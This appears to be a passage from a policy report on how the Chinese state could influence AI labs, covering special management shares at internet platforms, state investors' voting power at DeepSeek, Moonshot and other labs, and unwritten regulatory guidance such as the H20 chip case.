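The next step down is a Chinese subsidiary, typically one that holds licences. Weibo's annual report for 2025, filed with the US securities regulator, describes this part of the structure. Stock market investors own shares in a Cayman Islands company. China restricts foreign ownership of businesses such as Beijing Weimeng Technology, which holds Weibo's internet content licence and domain names, so the Cayman company owns no shares in it. Four employees of Weibo or its parent, Sina, own 99% of Weimeng. Contracts transfer their votes and almost all the economic benefit to Weibo Technology, a subsidiary the Cayman company owns. Accountants call a company controlled by contract in this way a variable interest entity. Weibo earned 85.9% of its 2025 revenue through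 Weimeng and its other variable interest entities.

Wangtou Tongda owns the remaining 1% of Weimeng. It invested 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 and received the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors. It can also veto certain content decisions and future financings. Lawyers call these reserved matters, meaning decisions that need the consent of a particular shareholder or director as well as the usual majority. Weibo describes the two categories but doesn't publish the full list.

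Wangtou Tongda did not sign the contracts that bind the four employees, so Weibo cannot vote the state's 1% stake, buy it on demand or hold it as collateral. Weibo still concludes that it controls Weimeng, but only for accounting purposes. That test depends on who directs the business and who gains or loses from it, so it cannot show whether Weibo's managers would feel free to ignore the state's director on a politically sensitive question.

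### The stakes bought since 2020

The four purchases through Wangtou companies, and a similar one at the short-video company Kuaishou, followed much the same pattern.

| Group | Subsidiary | State shareholder of 1% | Date | Price | State's director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | Wangtou Tongda | April 2020 | 10.7 million yuan | One of three |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | Wangtou Zhongwen | April 2021 | 2 million yuan | Wu Shugang, one of three |
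| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | Unknown | Probably Shi Yesen |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | Wangtou Suicheng | January 2023 | Unknown | Probably Zhou Mo |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | Wangtou Zhicheng | October 2023 | 600,000 yuan | Unknown |

The prices suggest the state was buying influence. Beijing ByteDance Technology had registered capital of 200 million yuan after the deal, so the 2 million yuan that Wangtou Zhongwen paid was exactly the face value of 1%. The price did not reflect the value of the business behind Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. In Weibo's case, the 1% stake is in a company that passes most of its economic benefit to another part of the group.

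ByteDance's charter gives the most detailed picture of a state director's rights. The Financial Times saw the documents and reported in The Irish Times that Wu Shugang holds one of three board seats. Wu had led the CAC division that supervises online commentary. He has a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the appointment and pay of the top three executives. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these issues.

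Wu has stronger powers over content. He can chair the company's content safety committee or choose its chair, and he can have a board meeting called at his request. The charter also requires his approval for "appointing or dismissing the editor in chief", the person responsible for censorship on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. Wu can therefore reject a candidate or protect the current editor, but he needs other directors to install someone new. The Financial Times, which quotes the clause, describes it more broadly as a right to appoint the editor.

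According to Sayari, the editor-in-chief at the time of the deal was Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of ByteDance's Party committee. Wu's veto therefore covered the job held by the company's Party leader. The South China Morning Post named Zhang and two other executives as Wu's fellow directors, which would make a board of at least four. The charter is better evidence for the number of seats, though the board may have changed around the time of the deal.

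ByteDance describes the stake as a local licensing matter. According to NDTV, a spokesperson told Reuters in 2021 that the subsidiary handled only certain video and information services in China and held part of their licensing. The company later told the Financial Times that the subsidiary had no ownership of, visibility into or input on its global operations. An unnamed source cited by Euronews supports part of this account, saying that Wangtou Zhongwen owns no shares in TikTok or its Cayman Islands parent company. In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service. Two unnamed sources called this an attempt to separate Wu and the Chinese business from ByteDance's global products.

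A source quoted by Reuters (2021) said ByteDance agreed to the CAC's stake in late 2019, some months before the first Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok. Sayari repeats a common explanation from media reports, that the CAC bought the stake to keep control of TikTok's algorithm during that dispute. If the Reuters source is right, this cannot have been the original reason, though the dispute may have made the stake more valuable to Beijing.

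Two people involved told the Financial Times that officials wanted more control over content on Alibaba's video service Youku and its web browser UCWeb. As part of the deal, Guangzhou Lujiao appointed a director named Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. Alibaba did not comment.

In January 2023 a person close to Tencent said the company was pushing for a government entity from Shenzhen, its home city, to take the share instead of the Beijing-based fund. Tencent does not seem to have succeeded. Josh Ye of Reuters reported, citing a company database, that the fund's subsidiary took 1% of Shenzhen Yayue on 18 October. Tencent declined to comment. Until then a Tencent subsidiary had owned all of Shenzhen Yayue, according to ThePrint. ThePrint also reported that these stakes only "sometimes" come with a board seat or other rights, so Weibo's terms may not apply at Tencent.

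Kuaishou's state shareholder is a Beijing broadcaster, and its terms seem weaker. Sayari cites a November 2022 Reuters headline in which Kuaishou denied that the broadcaster had any veto over its business. Kuaishou had an interest in reassuring investors, but a listed company also takes a risk if it misdescribes a shareholder's rights. A state entity's 1% stake therefore does not prove that the state has a veto.

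### What a director can block

If a three-member board decides by majority and has two directors from management and one from the state, the state's director cannot cancel a project alone. The seat gives the state information and a chance to persuade the other directors, but its director needs one of their votes to pass a proposal.

Now suppose the charter requires the state director's consent for certain matters, including the choice of editor-in-chief. Management proposes a new editor and wins the vote two to one, but the appointment fails because the state director refuses consent. The state director then proposes someone else, and that appointment also fails because management votes against it.

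| Proposal | Votes for and against | Result by majority | Result with a state veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management wants a change and the state's director objects | 2–1 | Passes | Fails |
| The state's director wants a change and management objects | 1–2 | Fails | Fails |

The veto lets the state's director block changes, but it is a poor tool for stopping work already under way. Engineers who have started a training run do not need the board to approve it again, so the director has nothing to veto. A proposal to shut the run down belongs in the second row of the table, where the state's director loses with or without a veto.

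The state's director could stop a training run before it starts if the charter lists large computing budgets as a reserved matter. The director could also block the release of a finished model if the charter lists releases, or if the company accepts that publishing a model is a content decision. Refusing every new budget might eventually end a research programme. But none of the known rights mention training, computing budgets or model releases. ByteDance's directors do vote on investment plans, though it is unclear whether Wu could block one alone.

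A state director with a veto over financings, like the one at Weibo, might be able to stop a lab indirectly by refusing to let it raise money it needed halfway through a project. This would work best against a company that was short of cash and had no other way to pay for its chips. It would be too slow to interrupt a training run that the company had already paid for.

A charter could also give a state director the right to order a suspension without the other directors' agreement. Of the documented rights, Wu's right to lead the content safety committee comes closest to this, but it concerns what appears on ByteDance's platforms. An order to shut down a research computation would need a much broader clause.

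The structure of a large group creates a second problem for officials. Suppose one subsidiary holds the licences for the group's apps and has the state's director on its board, while another employs the group's AI researchers and rents the chips they use. The first subsidiary's board could not order the other's engineers to stop a training run, even by unanimous vote. That order would have to come from the engineers' own managers or from the parent that controls both subsidiaries.

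The licensed subsidiary could still refuse to put the finished model in its apps. This would hurt the AI team commercially and might make the next model harder to justify, but the team would keep the current model and the means to continue training. If the group moved its researchers into the licensed subsidiary, the state's director would sit on the board that oversees them, but management could still outvote that director two to one.

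These limits apply to formal rights, but managers may give way before a vote. They know that the CAC backs the state's director and can threaten the licensed subsidiary to make the parent stop work elsewhere in the group. The CAC could make that threat without owning a share, so the director would mainly deliver the message privately and see how the company responded.

### Control or licensing

Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the stakes give the government substantial control. She told Global Finance that the shares in Sina and ByteDance had let the government appoint a director, veto important corporate decisions and have a more direct say over content. In the Reuters report, Feng Chucheng, a partner at the consultancy Plenum, compared the shares to a sword of Damocles, constantly reminding companies that the authorities were watching their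 data security.

The ByteDance charter supports Zhang's claim about content control. Anyone who must consent to replacing the chief censor has real influence over what that censor does, even without any public disagreement. Weibo's annual report also supports her claim about vetoes, but the categories it lists are narrower than "important corporate decisions" might suggest. Neither document gives the state's director overall authority to run the company.

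Other evidence suggests that companies accepted the share mainly as a condition of doing business in online media. Reuters' source on ByteDance recalled an implied promise that the share would help a company get a news licence. Yidian Zixun, Qutoutiao, Sina News and ByteDance's Toutiao all obtained licences within two years of agreeing to the share. This suggests that it helped, but measuring how much would require a comparison with similar companies that refused. The four companies may also have made other changes that officials wanted.

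In the same report, one source told Reuters that Wu, the state director, had an office in one of ByteDance's Beijing buildings but rarely attended meetings, and that the company usually dealt with the CAC directly. The source was anonymous and described only one director in 2021, so Wu's role may have grown since. The account still counts against the idea that the board seat had become the CAC's main way to supervise ByteDance, since the regulator had little need to argue its case at board meetings when it could deal with the company directly.

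Licensing alone cannot explain every purchase. By 2021 officials had begun to seek stakes in companies with large amounts of important data, according to Reuters. One was Full Truck Alliance, which matches lorries with freight. It disclosed the China Internet Investment Fund as a shareholder in May 2021, and a source described the holding as essentially a special management stake. DiDi was also discussing such a stake. Neither company was mainly a news business, so officials were willing to use these stakes well beyond their original legal setting.

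Some companies may hope that a state shareholder will protect them, which could explain why they have tried to find a friendly one. Besides Tencent, the video platform Bilibili pushed for a state shareholder from its home city of Shanghai, two people told the Financial Times. A local shareholder might share the city's interest in the company's success and speak for the company in Beijing.

Full Truck Alliance's experience suggests that the protection is weak. The fund had invested in the company in 2019 or 2020, but the CAC still opened an investigation into it in July 2021. Weibo has not gained every licence it wants either. It reported in 2026 that Weimeng still could not qualify for an online audio and video licence, which normally requires state ownership or control. Evidently, the stake Wangtou Tongda bought in 2020 did not make Weimeng state-controlled for this purpose. Weibo was also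 still discussing an internet publishing permit with the regulator.

The evidence best supports the view that special management shares give the state limited control. A state director can have a decisive say over the people and committees that manage content, while owners and managers keep most other decisions. Companies accept this because the CAC can make it hard for them to operate. The share turns some of the regulator's existing influence into charter rights, which cover far fewer decisions than officials might try to influence by telephone.

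No public evidence shows that a state director has used a veto or stopped a major project at any of these companies. This is only weak evidence that the vetoes do not matter, because board minutes are private and managers who expect a refusal may never put a proposal to the vote. Wu could also withhold approval of an editor without attending many meetings. Claims about how forcefully the state uses these rights therefore rest on the wording of charters and on unnamed sources.

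### Whether any AI lab has issued one

No independent Chinese AI lab is known to have issued a special management share. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu through company registers and stock exchange filings as of 6 August 2026. It identified state investors behind several of them, including the national AI fund's 0.28% of DeepSeek, but no special management shares. A state investor's stake is not a special management share unless the investor also has special rights.

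A lab could have issued a special management share without outsiders noticing. Chinese company records do not label these shares, as Sayari points out, so researchers look for a stake of about 1%, a state owner further up the ownership chain and a new director with links to a regulator. Registration can also come long after the agreement, as it did at ByteDance, where it took about a year and a half. With the same delay, any deal made after early February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek became famous, could have been missing from the records that WireScreen used.

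A hidden share is less likely at Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, because a state veto over important decisions would be difficult to leave out of their listing documents. This reasoning doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, which were still private in August.

The labs may not have needed to offer a special management share. The 2017 rules attach the share to news licences, while public chatbots go through the separate filing and security assessment for generative AI. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the news rules cover apps that provide reports or comments on politics, the economy and other public affairs. A chatbot that summarises the day's news might fall within that definition if officials read it broadly. The stake in Full Truck Alliance also suggests that officials can ask for a share even when a company has no obvious need for a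 news licence.

If DeepSeek issued a share on Weibo's terms, the state could appoint one of three directors and veto certain financings and content decisions. A lab may employ its researchers in the same company that runs its chatbot, which would remove one barrier that exists at the platforms. In that case, the state's director could ask the board directly about a training run and might delay funding for the next one. The director would still need the support of at least one of the other two to stop a run in progress.

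## State investors and voting power at the independent AI labs

DeepSeek has one state shareholder that can vote. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought 0.28% of the company in June 2026 and appears to have bought a little more in the autumn. Other state investors, including the carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, have invested far more but reportedly have no votes. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to control about 90% of the votes. The state holds larger stakes in some other labs, but no state investor there is known to have enough votes to decide anything alone.

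### DeepSeek's first round

Liang paid for DeepSeek out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until June 2026, when the company raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang became the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. There had been speculation that the state's main chip fund would lead the round. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the CATL group about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

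The commercial investors accepted unusual terms. Reuters, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that they had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its votes and was exempt from the five-year restriction. Reuters could not verify the report.

A registry filing in July confirmed part of this account. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), DeepSeek gained two shareholders, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52% and the national AI fund with about 0.28%. Tencent held just over a third of the partnership, and CATL, NetEase, JD.com and several investment firms held most of the rest.

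In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while limited partners supply money and share the profits. The general partner of Hangzhou Chengli is Hangzhou Chengce, a consulting company. Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). Tencent therefore owns part of a partnership that owns part of DeepSeek, and Liang's company votes the partnership's DeepSeek shares.

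The fund seems to have paid the same price as the other investors. 郑 puts its investment at about 980 million yuan, which is 0.28% of 350 billion. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) gives a similar valuation, 320 to 350 billion yuan, based on listed companies' disclosures about their own small stakes. One of Jiang's sources gave 400 billion, but at that price even 1 billion yuan would have bought only 0.25%.

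The filing's July figures do not confirm that Liang paid in his own 20 billion yuan. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million to about 16.45 million yuan, and the partnership and the fund account for the whole increase. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, their new shares were worth about 31 billion, roughly the size of the round without Liang. He may have paid his share in a separate step.

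### The autumn round

According to people quoted by Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, DeepSeek told some would-be investors in July that it was suspending its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to earlier investors. The company had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan. By the end of October it had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion.

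DeepSeek appears to have set the terms again. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told they could not negotiate, and they received little information about the company, according to a person quoted in 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. The sources are unnamed, but if they are right, at least one state investor had to choose between Liang's terms and no stake.

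On 17 November DeepSeek registered the new shares, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. They went mainly to a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which now holds 17.265% of the company. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) lists the stakes of the partnership's 31 outside partners, the largest being Tencent and the CATL funds with about 9.6% each. Liang's Hangzhou Chengce also manages this partnership, though it contributed only 0.0001% of the capital.

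State investors supplied about 27% of the money in this round, against 2% in the first round in June, according to 智东西's October summary of a report by The Information. China Mobile has 7.65% of the new partnership, which works out at 1.3% of DeepSeek, and China Telecom's share works out at 0.5% of DeepSeek. Together with vehicles linked to CITIC Securities, China Life and the investment bank CICC, they hold almost a quarter of the partnership, or 4.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile has a larger economic interest in DeepSeek than the national AI fund does, but 郑 reports that investors in this round have no votes either.

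The evidence for these terms varies considerably because Chinese company registers list shareholders but not their private agreements.

| Term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Direct shareholders and partners, with their percentages | Registry filings |
| Liang's company manages both partnerships | Registry filings |
| Sums invested and valuations | Mostly unnamed sources, though several figures fit the filings |
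| Commercial investors have no votes | Unnamed sources; the partnership structure supports them |
| Five-year lock-up in June, and the fund's exemption | Unnamed sources only |
| A veto or board seat for the fund | No public evidence either way |

The partnership agreements are also private. They could require Liang's company to consult the investors before voting on certain matters, although an investor with no room to negotiate is unlikely to have obtained such a clause.

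### What the fund's votes are worth

Shareholders in a limited company such as DeepSeek vote in proportion to their capital contributions, unless the charter provides otherwise. In July the fund held 0.28%, or about 46,000 yuan of registered capital. In November DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan. If the fund bought nothing more, its share fell to 0.23%.

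The fund probably did buy more. The Information reported that it invested a second billion yuan in the autumn, and the changes in registered capital support that report. Registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), and the new partnership took 3,438,974 yuan of it. The remaining 32,237 yuan is 0.16% of the company, which is what a billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion.

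The other calculation starts from Tencent's reported investment of 10 billion yuan. If that bought 9.57% of the partnership, the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan in total, a billion less than the reported size of the round. The national AI fund is not among the 31 partners, so it could well have invested the missing billion directly. Its total stake would then be about 0.39%. This is an inference, but the numbers match closely.

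| Holder | Share of DeepSeek | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly and indirectly | About 67.4% | Liang, probably for nearly all of it |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (autumn investors) | 17.3% | Liang's company |
| Hangzhou Chengli (June investors) | About 7.0% | Liang's company |
| National AI fund | 0.23%, or more likely 0.39% | The fund |
| Others | About 8% | Unclear |

The first figure is IT之家's estimate of Liang's share of the company's value, so his exact share of the votes may differ. Older partnerships hold some of his shares and probably most of those in the last row. One of these partnerships, Ningbo Cheng'en, is a direct shareholder alongside Liang, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. If Liang votes all the shares in the first three rows, he controls almost 92% of the votes.

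Under the Company Law, an ordinary shareholder resolution in a limited company needs more than half of the votes, and a major change, such as a merger or a new charter, needs two-thirds. Liang's own 67.4% is just above two-thirds, and his company also votes other investors' shares, which takes him far above it. The fund would need about 85 times its probable stake to reach the third of the votes that can block a major change. It also could not demand a special shareholders' meeting, which takes a tenth of the votes.

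Even a much larger stake would be an awkward way to stop a training run. Shareholders elect directors and approve major changes to the company, but they do not normally vote on individual training runs. A state investor with a majority could replace the directors, who could then appoint new managers to stop the run. At DeepSeek, only Liang has enough votes to replace the directors. His control would also help officials if they persuaded him to stop a run, because no outside investor could outvote him.

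### What else the fund might have

The fund could still influence DeepSeek in ways that don't depend on its share of the votes. As a direct shareholder, it has a legal right to see the charter, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports, and it can ask to inspect the accounts. China Mobile has no such right at DeepSeek itself, because it owns part of a partnership instead. The accounts could show heavy spending on chips or rented machines, but not whether a particular training run was still going that week.

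The fund might also have a veto or a board seat under an unpublished agreement, although nobody has publicly identified a director from the fund. It had enough bargaining power, or enough goodwill from Liang, to win exceptions that Tencent did not get, and it could have asked for these rights at the same time. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 杨. If the listing goes ahead, the prospectus should show whether the fund has either right.

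The fund's identity may matter more than either. Fan and Li describe it as one of the vehicles leading Beijing's AI efforts. If its representative raised a concern about a model, Liang would have to consider who else in Beijing shared it. That would give him a reason to listen, but a ministry could raise the same concern without owning a share.

The stake resembles a special management share in that it is tiny, a state investor holds it directly, and it carries privileges that other outside investors lack. But those privileges, a vote and the freedom to sell, are rights that shareholders usually have and that the commercial investors gave up. At Weibo, the state has a director and a veto, which go well beyond usual shareholder rights.

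The price also differed. The state paid only face value for its share of ByteDance's subsidiary, while the national AI fund bought into DeepSeek at the same valuation as the commercial investors. The DeepSeek stake has no known connection to the CAC or to a news licence, and it looks more like an investment that Beijing wanted on good terms than a way to supervise content.

### The other independent labs

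WireScreen traced the five labs' shareholders back through funds and partnerships to the ultimate owners. Its look-through figures, from August 2026, measure each owner's share of a lab's value but not the owner's votes.

| Lab | Control | State holdings traced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang, 81.6% before the autumn round | 0.28%, the national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin, 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, eighteen government bodies |
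| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure reported |
| StepFun | Updated register still pending | State investors present, percentages unknown |

These figures cover the Chinese operating company, except at MiniMax, where they cover the whole listed group. At Moonshot they leave out the overseas holding company, whose owners do not appear in Chinese filings. WireScreen's 0.28% for DeepSeek is probably also incomplete. It seems to leave out several large state-owned banks, which 证券时报 found had an indirect interest in DeepSeek through the National Green Development Fund.

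Registered names can mislead as well. WireScreen attributes 1.7% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0% to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders. Their combined 2.7% is close to the 2.8% implied by Tencent's share of the June partnership, so it is probably Tencent's own investment, held through a vehicle registered to its founders. Likewise, a state body named at the end of an ownership chain does not necessarily make the decisions.

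A state investor would find it hardest to gain voting power at MiniMax. Yan's companies held only 22.7% of the shares after MiniMax sold new stock in July, but his shares carry extra votes. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%.

Zhipu is more open to outside influence because its controlling group holds less than a third of the shares. The company grew out of the computer science department at Tsinghua, a public university. Tsinghua and government bodies together hold 8.4% of the shares. They could influence a close vote, but they would need support from many private shareholders to win it.

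### Why scattered stakes do not add up to command

Moonshot has the largest state holdings that WireScreen could measure, and none of them appear on its direct share register. The thirteen direct shareholders of its Beijing company include Yang, Tencent and several investment funds, but no government body. WireScreen found eighteen government bodies with indirect stakes. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7% and the central agency that manages state companies 1.3%. The city government of Yangzhou has 1%, and the smallest holders have 0.1% each.

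For example, suppose a city supplies a fifth of the money in the growth fund that owns 11.8% of Moonshot. The city's look-through stake is a fifth of 11.8%, which gives it about 2.4% of Moonshot's profits. But the city usually has no vote at Moonshot, because the fund's manager normally chooses the investments and votes the shares on behalf of all the investors, public and private.

Some investors hold their stakes through even longer chains. One fund managed by the investment firm Monolith put about 7.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek's autumn round, and Yang found thirteen listed companies among the fund's investors, including the drinks chain Mixue. Mixue owns part of a fund that owns part of a partnership that owns part of DeepSeek. Such an indirect stake is unlikely to give Mixue a say over DeepSeek's next model, and a city finance bureau at the end of a similar chain has no stronger claim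 to one.

Government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot. Even if they could all vote their shares, they would be well below the third needed to block a major change. WireScreen separately records 4.5% for state enterprises, 3.6% for government guidance funds and 1.8% for state-linked insurers, and it warns against adding up the first two categories. Adding all of these to the 18.1% despite that warning gives only 28%. Yang's 51.8% is enough to pass ordinary resolutions alone, but unlike Liang he needs other shareholders' support to change the charter.

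The government bodies also want different things. A pension fund needs returns to pay pensioners, while a city may hope that a lab will open an office there. The Party outranks all of them and could in principle tell them to act together, but officials with enough authority to do that could also contact Yang directly. Otherwise, the government bodies would have to press their fund managers, who also have duties to private investors, and the managers would have to press Yang.

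State investors have more influence when a lab needs new money. A fund manager who hopes to raise the next fund from a city government has reason to take the city's wishes seriously, and a founder seeking investment has reason to please both the manager and the city. The state therefore has some influence over whether a lab can afford to train its next large model, but not over a training run the lab has already paid for.

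StepFun is an example of a lab that depends heavily on such support. Shanghai's state investment company invested in its December 2024 funding round, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). More Shanghai state investors and China Life followed in January 2026. In all, StepFun raised more than 20 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, but expected only about 1.2 billion yuan in revenue for the full year, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026).

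On 24 November China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation into Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, who had championed StepFun. Shortly afterwards, StepFun and Infinigence, a supplier of computing power, suspended their planned Hong Kong listings, according to two unnamed people in a Reuters report summarised in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026). The investigation had put state-backed AI investments under review. It is unclear whether officials asked for the suspensions or the companies chose to wait.

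The change in StepFun's plans did not require a shareholder vote. The suspension delayed a source of funding, but no one has reported that it interrupted any training. A long delay could still force a company with StepFun's finances to cut back its research. DeepSeek, which has reportedly raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds, could keep training for much longer without new investors.

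## Unwritten instructions from regulators

Officials can tell a company what they want without owning shares in it. They can telephone a manager or call a meeting and make a request without putting it in writing. Such unpublished instructions, which have no formal legal decision behind them, are called window guidance. Chinese banks have mostly followed it, and technology companies seem to have done so when officials discouraged them from buying American chips. It works less well when a company cannot do what officials ask, or can get what it wants elsewhere. No public report describes officials using window guidance to stop a training run.

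### From bank lending to technology

The term "window guidance" comes from Japan, where the central bank used to steer how much commercial banks lent. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, adopted the method in 1998, just after abolishing a plan that directly controlled lending by state-owned banks, as Chen, Funke and colleagues explain in *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (2020). Central bankers told the banks at regular monthly meetings how much they should lend. They concentrated on the four largest state-owned banks but also guided smaller ones. Sometimes they also steered lending by sector, for example by limiting property loans or promoting loans to small businesses.

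Chen and colleagues attribute some of the method's success to political rank. The governor of the central bank outranks the heads of the state-owned banks, so a bank chief who ignored the guidance would be defying a superior.

Banking and securities regulators later used the same method. Separately, propaganda and cyberspace officials have long sent websites unpublished instructions about what to delete. The large internet platforms had therefore been receiving unwritten orders for years before officials began telling AI companies which chips to avoid.

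### Whether the banks complied

Central bankers give much of their guidance in private, which makes it hard to measure. Chen and colleagues read the central bank's quarterly policy reports and scored its attitude to lending in each quarter from 1998 to mid-2016. They relied on earlier research for the years before the reports began in 2001. The scale runs from −2, for explicitly discouraging credit growth, to +2, for explicitly encouraging it. The score was −2 in 2003 and 2004, when lending was growing too fast, and +2 at the end of 2008, during the global financial crisis.

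A high score followed by more lending would not prove that banks obeyed, because a change in the economy could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated what the score should have been, given economic conditions:

Sₜ = c + β₁Sₜ₋₁ + β₂πₜ₊₁ + β₃gₜ₊₁ + εₜ

Sₜ is the score this quarter and Sₜ₋₁ is the score last quarter. The next two terms are forecasts of next quarter's inflation (π) and output gap (g), the difference between actual production and its normal level. The remainder, εₜ, is the part of the guidance that these conditions do not explain, which Chen and colleagues treat as a surprise to the banks.

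These surprises helped predict later lending in a statistical model with four variables, but lending did not help predict the surprises. One would expect this if banks were responding to the guidance. State-owned banks complied more than other banks, though lending by both groups moved in the same direction.

The result is good evidence that guidance influenced lending overall, but it does not give a compliance rate for individual banks. The central bank also tended to move interest rates and reserve requirements in the same direction as its guidance, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of guidance alone is hard to isolate.

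The scores also depend on what the central bank chose to say publicly, so they would miss private guidance to banks. In spring 2021, for example, the research firm Capital Economics pointed to media reports that the central bank was instructing banks to slow their lending, while its public statements sounded much more relaxed.

Guidance should be weaker for an AI lab than for a state-owned bank. The state does not appoint the lab's founder, so the lab is more like the private banks that complied less. Regulators also receive regular lending figures that show which banks went over their quota, but they have no comparable figures on training runs.

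### How one instruction travels

The best-documented AI case concerns the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to sell in China under American export controls. The US government stopped sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. Chinese officials then began discouraging companies from buying the chip. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to news organisations that August.

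The Financial Times reported that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT were involved in the decision. Some senior leaders had reportedly taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that America was not selling China even its third-best chips. Officials also had older reasons to act, including worries about security and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. It is not known who made the final decision.

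Reuters reported that officials summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies and asked why they needed the H20. The Information reported that the CAC spoke to more than a dozen companies at a meeting.

The reports disagree on how strong the instruction was. Bloomberg described notices that discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work. One of Reuters' sources said officials had not ordered companies to stop buying it. The Information reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases. All three could be right if different officials spoke to different companies, or if managers understood the same words differently. Officials published no text of the instruction, no penalty and no end date.

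By asking companies to justify their purchases, officials also learned how many chips the companies planned to buy. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of them then told Nvidia's server suppliers to stop work, so suppliers could see some of the effects too.

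Nvidia's accounts are the strongest evidence that Chinese companies complied with the guidance. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. It blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. American licensing had also held up deliveries, so the Chinese guidance does not explain the whole fall. Even so, sales that low make large orders from Chinese companies unlikely.

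Window guidance has no formal expiry date. Officials can stop asking about it, allow exceptions or replace it with a published rule. Dikau and Volz show in *Out of the window?* (2021) that formal guidelines on green finance replaced the central bank's informal targets for lending to environmentally friendly projects. If officials simply stop asking, a company may not know whether it is free to act or whether they have only stopped paying attention.

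### Regulatory talks and Party documents

A regulatory talk, or *yuetan*, can look much like window guidance, since officials use both to tell managers what to change. But the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law provide for such talks, allowing officials who find a serious risk to summon a company's representatives and require them to correct it.

The CAC's 2015 rules on talks with online news providers are more detailed. Officials must tell the company the reason in advance, send at least two enforcement officers and keep a record. If the company does not correct the problem, they can then warn it, fine it, suspend it or revoke its licence.

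Regulators used both methods in the H20 case. On 31 July 2025 the CAC announced on its website that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip and hand over supporting documents. It named the three laws it was relying on. Regulators made no comparable announcement about their instructions to Nvidia's Chinese customers.

Internal Party documents are in writing, but they are meant for Party bodies and officials. In Document No. 9 of 2013, for example, the Central Committee's General Office warned officials against ideas such as constitutional democracy and a free press. The document became public only through a leak. State agencies also issue secret documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that one of these, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. Officials reportedly let executives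 read it but not copy it. A private company is more likely to learn of such a document from an official who passes on its contents, and that message is a form of window guidance.

| | Window guidance | Regulatory talk | Internal Party document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Company managers | Company managers | Party bodies and officials |
| Specific legal basis | Usually none | Several laws | The Party's own rules |
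| Record | Often none | Often an official record, sometimes an announcement | A written text, often secret |
| If the addressee ignores it | No direct legal penalty | Possible penalty for the underlying violation | Party discipline |

The Data Security Law covers data processing whether or not a company offers a public service, so officials could intervene in training more easily with a regulatory talk under that law than with a suspension under the generative AI rules. They could summon DeepSeek's managers over risks in its training data and demand corrections. They would still need to identify a data risk, and a demand to abandon the model would go well beyond correcting it.

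### What a company can contest

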